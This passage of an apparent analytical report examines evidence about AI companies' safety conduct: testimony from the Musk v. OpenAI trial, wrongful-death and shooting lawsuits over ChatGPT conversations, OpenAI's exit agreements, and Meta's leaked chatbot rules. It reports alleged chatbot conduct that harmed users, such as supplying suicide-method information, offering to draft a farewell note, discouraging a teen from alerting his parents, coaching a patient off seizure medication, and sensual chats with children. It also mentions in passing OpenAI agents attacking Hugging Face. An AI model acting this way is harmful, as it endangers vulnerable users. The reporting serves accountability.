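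The directors' and Sutskever's accounts corroborate each other less than they seem to, because the directors' views partly came from him. Toner testified that the board's move against Altman began when Sutskever confided his concerns. McCauley said the board was also hearing concerns from other senior staff, and documents from those people would be better corroboration.

Altman told Musk's lawyer, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He also said that OpenAI could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI only by becoming a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Musk's lawyers confronted him with criticism from former colleagues and with OpenAI's dealings with companies in which he held a stake, such as the fusion company Helion. Axios does not report him conceding anything about safety reviews.

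Altman also said that Musk had tried to kill the charity, "I guess twice". Musk's lawyer objected and the judge struck the remark from the record, so the jury had to disregard it. Reporters could still print it, and readers of trial coverage can easily mistake a struck remark for evidence.

### What the experts could add

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk about how nonprofit boards should behave. He had no firsthand knowledge of OpenAI's conduct. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him to assume certain facts and say what they would mean.

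In one of these hypotheticals, Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. His answer explains why skipping a review would matter, but it isn't evidence that Altman skipped one, because Schizer was asked to assume that he had.

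Schizer charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned at least $300,000. When Microsoft's lawyer said that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology, he replied that he didn't need to in order to judge a board's responsibilities. That is a fair answer for a governance expert, but it also means that he couldn't say whether any particular review was adequate. The lawyer noted that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth an estimated $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it couldn't afford. Schizer answered that a board that had done its job could have obtained more.

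ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified for Musk's side, which he charged $5,000 an hour. He listed dangers including discrimination, misinformation and chatbots that draw some users into psychosis, and warned that a winner-take-all race for AGI was also a threat. Musk's own company is in that race. Russell's testimony was about the technology in general, so it gave jurors a reason to care about safety but didn't show what OpenAI had done.

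### The GPT-4 test in India

Campbell's most specific example was a test in India. She testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 there through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. That board, which was separate from the board of directors, reviewed models before release. According to TechCrunch, she said the model didn't present a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents and follow its safety processes reliably as the technology grew more powerful.

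This test and the GPT-4 Turbo release that Molo asked Schizer about are probably separate events, so proving one wouldn't prove the other. Both allegedly involved a version of GPT-4 and a missing review, but Campbell described a deployment by Microsoft in one country, whereas Molo accused Altman of releasing a model himself and lying about the need for a review. The New York Times reported in 2024 that the Indian test took place in 2022, and OpenAI didn't introduce GPT-4 Turbo until November 2023.

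"GPT-4" is a loose description of the model tested in India. Microsoft, which ran the test, first told the New York Times that it hadn't used any OpenAI model. The company later acknowledged that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the safety board hadn't reviewed the test beforehand. This admission supports the main part of Campbell's account.

It is less clear who at OpenAI knew about the test in advance. Trial witnesses also described launches that OpenAI's directors hadn't known about, but news coverage of Campbell's testimony doesn't establish whether Altman approved the Indian test or whether Campbell learned of it firsthand. The test is therefore weak evidence against Altman personally, but better evidence that OpenAI's review process didn't reliably bind Microsoft, its most important business partner.

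The test shows a failure of procedure, but Campbell's account contains no evidence that it harmed anyone. If an airline skips an inspection and the plane lands safely, the airline has still broken its rule. Passengers have good reason to worry about the next flight, and much more reason if the airline skips inspections often. Similarly, a complete log of the safety board's reviews would be far more informative than a single missed review, because it would show how many models Microsoft and OpenAI released before the board had finished reviewing them.

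The test came before the White House commitments of July 2023 and before OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, so the rule at issue was internal, not a public promise. The GPT-4 Turbo allegation would be more serious if true, because OpenAI released that model after promising the White House that it would test its models, and because Molo accused Altman of lying about the review.

### What the judge kept out and what she let in

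Early in the trial, Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She added that it was also not about whether AI had damaged humanity. She wouldn't let Russell tell the jury that AGI might wipe out humankind, and she barred the word "extinction" as prejudicial, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. The limit was hard to enforce because Musk had already testified about keeping AI from "killing us all".

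Federal judges can exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. That was a reasonable concern here, because jurors who believed that OpenAI's work might end the human race could have ruled against it out of fear, whatever they thought about a donation made years earlier. But these limits also meant that neither side had to present a full account of how OpenAI tests its models. The lack of trial evidence about biological risks, for example, doesn't suggest that OpenAI handled them well or badly.

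Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that Musk fought to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, but the judge let OpenAI's lawyers ask about it. Musk had presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's safety mission, so his conduct at xAI was relevant to whether he was sincere. Outside the jury's presence, the judge remarked that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks he described.

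The cross-examination went badly for Musk. When OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, asked about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for a system card, Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?" Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* points out that his own company publishes such documents. Savitt also suggested that Grok had been trained on racist and sexist material. Musk answered that reading something racist doesn't make the reader a racist.

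These exchanges damaged Musk's credibility, but they are a poor basis for comparing the two companies, because a chief executive can be unfamiliar with a document that his staff prepare carefully.

Late in the trial, OpenAI's lawyers tried to introduce messages from Musk that they said showed he was suing to attack a competitor. The judge refused because the lawyers should have offered the messages earlier, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury therefore never considered the messages, which might have been revealing.

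### A verdict about dates

The jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May after deliberating for less than two hours. MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) reports that the jury needed to answer only two of the eight questions on its form. The jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the legal deadlines for claiming breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. His claim that Microsoft had aided the breach then failed too.

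International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cutoff dates as August 2021 for the first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for the third. Musk filed the federal suit in August 2024 and added Microsoft that November, so the dates correspond to filing limits of three, two and three years. The jury found that any harm Musk suffered came before those dates, and it didn't have to decide whether he had suffered any.

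Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the jury's advisory verdict, which was a finding about timing. "I think there's a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding," she said, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jury never reached OpenAI's defense of "unclean hands", which rested on Musk's attempts to hire its employees for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

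The jury answered only the questions about timing, so supporters of either side can easily overstate the result. MLex's summary describes a verdict that OpenAI and its leaders "did not breach" the trust, then explains that the jury decided only timing. Musk wrote afterwards that nobody following the case in detail doubted that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, and that the only question was when. The jury didn't decide whether they had. Even Savitt acknowledged that the verdict didn't resolve whether his clients had stayed true to the mission.

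### Whether Musk has appealed

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, but it is unconfirmed whether he has done so. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) states in its headline that he appealed, but its text says only that he announced he would. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Fight Heads to Appeal With Core Claims Untested* likewise describes the case as heading to appeal.

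Some of the confusion comes from another lawsuit, which is unrelated to the charitable trust. In July, xAI appealed the dismissal of its claim that OpenAI had stolen trade secrets, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

Procedure may also have delayed Musk. A losing party in federal court usually cannot appeal until the judge has dealt with every claim. The May trial covered only three of his dozens of claims, so Molo said he would ask for permission to appeal early. MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute* (2026) reports that the court appointed a mediator on 1 July for the remaining antitrust and other claims. Even if Musk won an appeal over the deadlines, the trial court would probably hold more proceedings before anyone decided whether OpenAI had breached a trust.

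### Evidence selected by two rivals

More than 20 witnesses testified at the trial, and hundreds of exhibits entered the record. Much of the story of Altman's firing was already known from interviews and leaks, and twelve former employees had criticized OpenAI's change of direction in a 2025 court brief. But unlike people giving interviews, witnesses at the trial testified under oath and faced cross-examination. Sutskever had to confirm that he wrote the memo accusing Altman and explain why he later backed him, and Campbell had to concede that the model in India wasn't very dangerous.

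James Rubinowitz, who teaches a course on AI in litigation at Cardozo School of Law, told Local News Matters that OpenAI had won but that "the worst documentary evidence about its governance" was now permanently public. A week before the verdict, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no decisive evidence and quoted the judge's view that the case depended on whom the jurors believed. Both assessments are plausible, because Sutskever's memo is embarrassing evidence about how OpenAI was run but doesn't prove that Musk's donations created a trust.

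The trial record is a poor sample of OpenAI's safety work because two competitors chose almost everything the jury saw. Musk's lawyers looked for evidence that Altman was dishonest and that OpenAI had put profit first, while OpenAI's lawyers looked for evidence that Musk wanted control and was suing out of rivalry. A safety review that went smoothly was of little use to Musk, and OpenAI could win without presenting one by showing that he had sued too late. Much of the record also concerns the company's early years and the crisis of 2023, long before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

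The rivalry helped test the evidence, because each side could pay excellent lawyers to attack the other's. The most reliable facts are those that neither side disputed, or that a witness conceded against the side that called them. Campbell's statement that the Indian test posed no huge risk is one such fact, because Musk's case would have been stronger if she had called it dangerous. Toner's and McCauley's judgments of Altman's character deserve more caution, because he disputed them under oath and no court decided who was right.

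Others can still use the record, as the coalition that wrote to California's attorney general in May did. They can also request evidence that the rivals had little reason to present. For example, a state suing over OpenAI's testing would have a much better reason than Musk had to demand the Deployment Safety Board's complete log of reviews, which would show whether the Indian test was an exception.

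## Chat logs in lawsuits over deaths and violence

A family suing over a death often has its main evidence before discovery begins, because the conversations are still on the dead person's phone or computer. Matthew and Maria Raine searched their 16-year-old son Adam's devices after he died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and found that he had been confiding in ChatGPT for months. They sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August. Few product injury suits start with such a full record of what the product did. But the Raines also have to prove that the chats helped cause Adam's death, while states suing over deceptive safety claims can avoid having to prove causation of this kind.

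### What a plaintiff has to prove

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff has to show that the company owed the victim a duty of care, that it failed to guard against a reasonably foreseeable risk, and that this failure caused harm. A defective-product claim depends more on the product than on how careful the company was. California courts use two tests for a defective design, and the Raines' lawyers rely on both in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits were greater. A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger it knew or could have known about.

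All of these claims require proof of causation. In California, a company's conduct counts as a cause if it was a "substantial factor" in the death, meaning it contributed in more than a trivial way. Worn tires and a speeding driver can both be substantial factors in one crash. But the plaintiff generally loses if the death would have happened without the company's conduct. Causation is harder to prove in suicide cases because courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link between the defendant and the death. Courts make exceptions, for example when the defendant's conduct brought on the state of mind that led to the suicide.

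The Raines' evidence supports different parts of their case:

| Evidence | What it mainly supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Defect and causation | What Adam would have done without the chatbot |
| Moderation scores | Foreseeable risk | Whether anyone at OpenAI saw them |
| Design decisions | Defect | Whether a safer design would have saved him |
| Release schedule | Carelessness | Whether longer testing would have found the fault |
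| Changes to written rules | Carelessness and defect | Whether they changed the model's replies |

### What the Raines allege

According to his parents, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024, and by late fall he was telling it about his anxiety and thoughts of suicide. By March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it. They allege that its replies drew him away from his family, gave him information about suicide methods, and offered to help him write a farewell note. In the last conversation, a few hours before his mother found him, the chatbot allegedly answered a practical question about his preparations and kept the conversation going.

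The lawyers also counted mentions of suicide. Adam mentioned it 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, about six times as often, though a reply that gives a suicide hotline number would also mention suicide. OpenAI did its own count and found that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Both counts could be correct, but jurors would need to read long stretches of the conversations to learn what a typical reply was like.

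The family's claims about ChatGPT's design concern its human-like manner, its tendency to agree with users, and a memory feature that OpenAI turned on by default. The family also points out that ChatGPT refuses requests for the full text of a copyrighted book, and argues that OpenAI could have built a similar block for conversations about suicide. The comparison shows that OpenAI knew how to make a model refuse, but software can recognize a request for a book much more easily than it can tell whether a teenager is planning suicide or asking for help.

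The evidence about the release schedule is less direct. The family alleges that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to 13 May 2024 to beat a Google event by a day, and that OpenAI compressed months of safety evaluation into a week. Their lawyers take much of this from press reports and former employees. Part of the evidence concerns OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, so more time might not have revealed how the model talks to a suicidal teenager.

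OpenAI's later test results are better evidence. In the GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The second test may have been harder in other ways, but the gap suggests that OpenAI could have found the weakness by testing the model the way people use it.

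### How OpenAI's rules on self-harm changed

The Raines amended their complaint on 22 October 2025 to add allegations about OpenAI's written rules, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025). OpenAI publishes these rules, now called the Model Spec, to set out how its models should behave. The July 2022 version required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. Five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced this with an instruction to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give them crisis resources where applicable. OpenAI also wrote that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and moved it to a section about taking extra care in risky situations.

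Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told TIME that OpenAI had made an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". The published rules show that OpenAI made a decision but don't give its reasons, which internal messages from the weeks before the launch might reveal.

The family's lawyers also describe a starker change than the quoted rules support. They call the 2022 version a ban on any discussion of suicide, but a boy who writes that life feels meaningless isn't requesting content that promotes self-harm. Both later versions still prohibited the assistant from encouraging or enabling self-harm. Keeping a suicidal person talking can also be reasonable, because a flat refusal may leave them alone with the thought. But the family can fairly reply that OpenAI could have required more than gentle encouragement. In September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT immediately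 tell such users that it isn't human and direct them to someone they trust or to 988, the American crisis line.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow its written rules, the Model Spec, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. If the family quotes the logs accurately, some of the replies broke the rule against enabling self-harm, so the model may have failed Adam partly because it didn't follow its rules. That failure could still be a defect, but the family would need records showing that OpenAI retrained GPT-4o to match the new wording before they could blame the rule change.

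Adam's parents rely partly on timing. His use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and the February revision came between those dates. But his parents also say his distress grew throughout the winter, which could have driven the increase. One person's log can't distinguish between the two explanations. OpenAI could check whether its model's replies to many other users changed that February, and the family's lawyers could demand those figures in discovery.

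### OpenAI's answer and the stage of the case

OpenAI answered the complaint on 25 November 2025. It called the death devastating but said a full reading of the chats showed that ChatGPT hadn't caused it. It cited messages in which Adam told the chatbot he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI also cited messages in which he described repeatedly reaching out, in his last weeks, to people he trusted.

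OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to an NBC News report quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Misuse is a weak defense when the company could have expected it, and OpenAI knew that teenagers talk to ChatGPT about their problems. The argument could still reduce an award, because a California jury can divide the fault. If jurors set the loss at $10 million and assigned 40% of the fault to Adam, his parents would receive $6 million.

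In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the family had quoted selected portions of the chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, citing their sensitivity. OpenAI wrote in a December update that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. That makes it less likely that the family was trying to hide the context, though this depends on what the sealed part contains.

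The case has moved slowly since then. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that, after a hearing in January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate the California suits and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. MLex counts 12 suits, while the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 and reports that one plaintiffs' lawyer objected. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that the motion for coordination discussed Raine alongside seven other cases. By early December, no trial date or ruling on what caused Adam's death had become public.

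### Whether he would have died anyway

The evidence that Adam was already at risk is strong, partly because some of it comes from his parents' lawyers, who quote a message in which he told ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. He also told it that his grandmother had recently died. But California law protects vulnerable people too, and a company that learns a user is vulnerable has more reason to expect harm. Adam had lived with suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, so his parents can reasonably ask what changed.

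The most useful evidence on this question is an exchange in which Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. According to the complaint, the chatbot urged him not to. A different answer might have alerted his parents. Nobody can be sure that it would have saved him, but whether this one reply made a difference is a much narrower question for a jury than whether months of conversation made a teenager suicidal.

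OpenAI can respond to that exchange by citing ChatGPT's replies urging him to seek help. The family argues that those referrals don't excuse the last conversation. Their side said OpenAI had "no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life", according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. The family's argument seems legally right, since a pharmacist who gives a hundred correct warnings can still be liable for one dangerous instruction. A jury would still have to decide whether the earlier referrals make it more likely that he would have died regardless of what ChatGPT wrote that night.

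The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, say he had no history of mental illness before his conversations with ChatGPT about Stoic philosophy turned toward suicide, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If so, OpenAI could not make the argument it makes about Adam, although a family may not know about an illness a teenager has hidden. His parents also stress that, 23 days before he died, he asked ChatGPT about ending his life and nobody alerted them.

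Causation may be easier to show in the case of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, because doctors can measure the effect of missing medication much better than the effect of a conversation. IBTimes UK reports in *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* that her parents allege ChatGPT designed a 25-day schedule for stopping her seizure medication. A medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy, and according to the complaint, tests found far too little of the drug in her body. Her neurologist has said he wouldn't have considered taking her off it. The court would still need to know whether she had already decided to stop taking it.

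### What OpenAI could have known

OpenAI runs software that scores messages for signs of self-harm, violence and other dangers. The Raines say it flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. No flag ended a conversation or alerted his parents.

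These numbers help show that the harm was foreseeable only if a person, or a system that could intervene, had them at the time. The lawyers write that OpenAI's technology could also have examined whole conversations, and that this "would have revealed" clear warning signs. That wording suggests OpenAI never ran such an analysis on Adam's chats. If so, the family can claim that OpenAI failed to look, which is different from claiming that it knew and did nothing. The software also scored his final photograph at 0% for self-harm risk. OpenAI could use that score to argue that it had no warning that night, and the family could use it to argue that the safety system was defective.

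A flag can also be wrong. Suppose 1,000 users in a million are in serious danger, and a filter classifies 99.8% of users correctly, the best accuracy the Raines' lawyers quote for OpenAI's tool. It would catch 998 of those in danger and wrongly flag 1,998 others, so two out of three flagged users would be false alarms. This is a good reason not to send police to every flagged user's home, but it does little to justify continuing a conversation about methods, because wrongly showing someone a hotline number does very little harm. Hundreds of flags on one account over four months should also be much more reliable than one flag.

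OpenAI admitted on the day the Raines first sued that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It wrote that it had learned this "over time" but gave no date. The date matters because a company can be negligent if it ignores a fault it knows about. The family may also be able to use changes OpenAI made after Adam's death, such as parental controls, as evidence for two of their claims, which are based on strict liability. California's ban on using later repairs to prove fault doesn't apply to strict liability.

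### When the victims are other people

In suits over violence, the plaintiffs usually don't have the chat logs, because the account belonged to the attacker. A court can order the company to hand them over. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge gave OpenAI until the 17th to provide an alleged stalker's chats to lawyers for the woman he allegedly threatened, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

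British Columbia is still trying to get the ChatGPT logs of an 18-year-old who killed eight people in the small town of Tumbler Ridge on 10 February 2026. Five of the victims were students at the local secondary school. The province sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September, alleging negligence, a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting". It wants money for a new school and an order requiring changes to ChatGPT. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI refused to let officials see the chats, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. OpenAI gave the chats to the Canadian police after the shooting.

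OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. The province alleges that the company's reviewers judged the user a credible risk and recommended telling the police, but that its leaders decided the case didn't meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat. OpenAI closed the account, and the shooter opened a second one. Altman has apologized for not alerting the police.

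The plaintiffs disagree about who made that decision. British Columbia says Altman and other leaders overruled the reviewers, citing whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Teachers and students who sued earlier that month say Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was in charge of the decision. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The plaintiffs probably don't know yet who made the decision, but discovery could show who read the recommendation and what reasons they gave.

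The province also has to show that OpenAI had a legal duty to act, which is harder here than in Raine. People generally have no duty to protect someone from another person's violence unless they have a special relationship with the attacker or the victim. In Tarasoff (1976), California's supreme court found such a relationship between a therapist and a patient who had threatened to kill a particular woman. A chatbot company isn't a therapist, and OpenAI's privacy policy allowed it to share a user's data with the authorities but didn't require it to. British Columbia could argue that OpenAI took on a protective role by having staff review dangerous conversations. If a court accepts that argument without also requiring companies to review conversations, a developer could reduce its liability by reviewing fewer of them.

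The province claims in its suit that "one telephone call" could have prevented the attack. To prove that, it would have to show what the police could lawfully have done and that this would still have prevented an attack eight months later. That gap helps OpenAI argue that the threat wasn't imminent in June. The chats on the second account may matter more, since they could contain warnings from much closer to the attack. The province also says that OpenAI didn't add a "red line" against violence to its written rules until December 2025. Because that change came before the shooting, it wouldn't be excluded by the federal rule against using later safety measures as proof of fault.

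A separate dispute in Florida concerns the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which two people died. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, alleges that ChatGPT either failed to "connect the dots" in its conversations with the accused gunman or was never properly designed to recognize the threat. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 25 November 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked a federal court to dismiss several amended suits over the shooting, arguing that established law doesn't recognize their claims.

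Florida's attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the shooting. A conviction would be hard to get, because a chatbot can't be prosecuted and a person is generally guilty of helping with a crime only if they intended it to happen. Prosecutors would have to show that people at OpenAI had that intent, which seems very unlikely, or that they were criminally reckless about a danger to human life. Evidence that employees knew about specific threats would matter more than anything ChatGPT wrote.

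Even a detailed log may not prove what its user did. James Gates of North Carolina is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors dropped the attempted murder case against her in April for insufficient evidence, Hindustan Times reports. The standard of proof is lower in civil court, but Gates still has to connect the conversations to harm he suffered.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies and the effect of settling

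Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a Florida federal court after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company makes Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, and it argued that the First Amendment protects what they write. In May 2025, in the best-known ruling on a chatbot death, Judge Anne Conway rejected the argument at that stage and let most of Garcia's claims proceed. The case never reached trial.

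Conway declined to hold, that early in the case, that the chatbot's output was speech. She did not rule that chatbots have no free speech protection, though people often describe the decision that way. She also allowed product claims about the app's design, as distinct from the ideas its characters expressed. Other judges don't have to follow her, but plaintiffs can now cite her reasoning when a company tries to end a case before discovery.

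Garcia and the companies she sued agreed to settle in January 2026 without disclosing the terms. This ended any chance of an appeals court ruling on the speech question in her case, or of a jury deciding whether the app contributed to her son's death. A settlement also stops depositions and demands for documents. Protective orders often require the lawyers to return or destroy what they have already received, and the contract may bar the parties from discussing it. The public then learns only what the parties had already filed openly. A grieving family may have good reasons to accept these terms, including avoiding a trial about their child's private life.

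Coordination gives the California cases some protection against this because plaintiffs can share discovery, so evidence from one case can remain useful to the others if the family in that case settles. OpenAI could still try to settle all of them together. Plaintiffs keep filing more suits, and Bernard and Hendrix counted five new private ones in one week of October.

By early December 2026, no judge was publicly known to have ruled that a jury may decide whether ChatGPT caused a death. In April, OpenAI failed to stop a federal suit over a murder-suicide in Connecticut, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, but the family still has to prove its claims. The closest jury verdict was against Meta and Google in Los Angeles that March, when jurors found that the design of the apps had been a substantial factor in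 the plaintiff's mental health problems. That plaintiff could testify about how the apps had affected her, while Adam Raine's parents have his messages but cannot ask him what he would have done without ChatGPT's replies.

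## Former employees, leaked documents and investigative reporting

Chat logs record what a model wrote, but the people who decided how it should behave work inside the company. When they talk to a reporter or hand over documents, the public can learn about a practice long before a court orders the company to disclose anything. Some of the best evidence about AI companies became public this way, as did some claims that officials, lawyers and other journalists have repeated many times without rechecking them.

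### How a reporter establishes a claim

If a source says that an AI company released a model before finishing its safety tests, a reporter would look for documents, such as the test schedule or an email approving the release, and for other people with direct knowledge of the release. Two engineers who ran the tests count as two sources, but if both had only heard about it from the same colleague, they would be closer to one.

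The reporter then asks the company for comment, which gives the company a chance to correct mistakes. Its answer can also be evidence if it includes something the reporter can check, such as how long the tests lasted.

A lawyer usually reads a damaging article before publication. In the United States, a prominent executive who sues for defamation generally has to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. So the lawyer asks what supports each accusation and whether the wording goes further than the evidence. This catches exaggeration, but the lawyer doesn't redo the reporting.

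When an article cites "people familiar with the matter", readers can't tell whether those people attended the meeting they describe, hold a grudge, or also spoke to another newspaper whose story seems to confirm the first. The reporter normally knows who they are, so readers rely on the reporter's judgment of them. Anonymity also puts the company at a disadvantage, because the details it needs to rebut an accusation may be ones that would identify the source.

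Documents help with this, though the leaker chooses which ones to release. Meta made that objection when Reuters reported, from internal files, that the company had projected earning about 10% of its 2024 revenue from advertising for scams and banned goods. According to the articles collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents gave "a selective view" and the true figure was lower. He wouldn't provide that figure, which made the objection much weaker.

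### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the news site Vox explained why so few former OpenAI employees were criticizing the company. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) described an exit agreement, which Piper had seen, that forbade departing staff to criticize OpenAI for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned and that was often worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, said publicly that he had given up what would probably have been a huge sum to leave without signing.

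OpenAI commented only after the article appeared on 17 May. It said it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources thought this was a new policy, but when she asked, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." The next day Sam Altman acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about canceling equity. He said OpenAI had never used it and that he hadn't known about it.

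On 22 May, Vox published documents that made Altman's claim not to have known about the equity provision harder to believe. He had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held employees' equity on 10 April 2023. Under these papers, former employees lost vested equity if they didn't sign a release within 60 days, and OpenAI could reduce a dismissed employee's holding to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter that repeated the 60-day rule. He told staff in a leaked message that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

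Altman approved the papers by signing them, but he may not have read them, since executives sign many long documents that their lawyers prepare. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the papers without his knowledge and received no direct answer. The documents prove that OpenAI's leaders signed papers giving the company this power, but they don't prove that Altman lied.

Emails that Vox reviewed show how OpenAI used the power. In two cases it gave people seven days to sign. When one asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity". After another former employee hired a lawyer, OpenAI told him instead that he would be shut out of future sales of its shares. Such sales may be the only way for shareholders in a private company to turn their shares into money. Departing staff could therefore have had good reason to keep quiet even if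 Altman is right that OpenAI never took back anyone's equity.

In response to the reporting, OpenAI apologized within a week and removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported on 23 May that the company was releasing a majority of its former employees from the clause, except where the agreement bound both sides. Even people who were released could be unsure what they were allowed to say. One former employee explained in *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI* that the agreement still seemed to forbid mentioning that it had ever existed, and discussed it openly only after emailing the company for permission.

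Vox's reporting on these agreements showed what employees could lose by leaving without signing, so the lack of public criticism from former staff before 2024 is not evidence that they had few worries about safety. When Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, left in May 2024, his first message was only "I resigned." A few days later, he said he was worried about the company's safety culture.

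### Meta's chatbot rules and the letter from 44 attorneys general

On 14 August 2025, Reuters published the contents of a leaked Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, set out which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. According to the Reuters story, reprinted in Dawn as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), the rules allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children. One example of an acceptable reply was a gushing compliment about the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The rules forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

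Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, which is unusually good support for a leak, and said it had removed the passages about flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Stone called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. "Erroneous" is hard to reconcile with the document, which says that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it, though they may have missed a few lines in 200 pages. Meta declined to share the revised version, so outsiders couldn't check the correction.

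The document shows what Meta permitted its chatbots to say, but not what they usually said. It states that the standards didn't necessarily describe ideal answers. Investigators would need conversation logs, or tests with accounts set up as children's, to find out how often a child received such a reply. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers, so the problem wasn't limited to the written standards, but neither report gives a rate.

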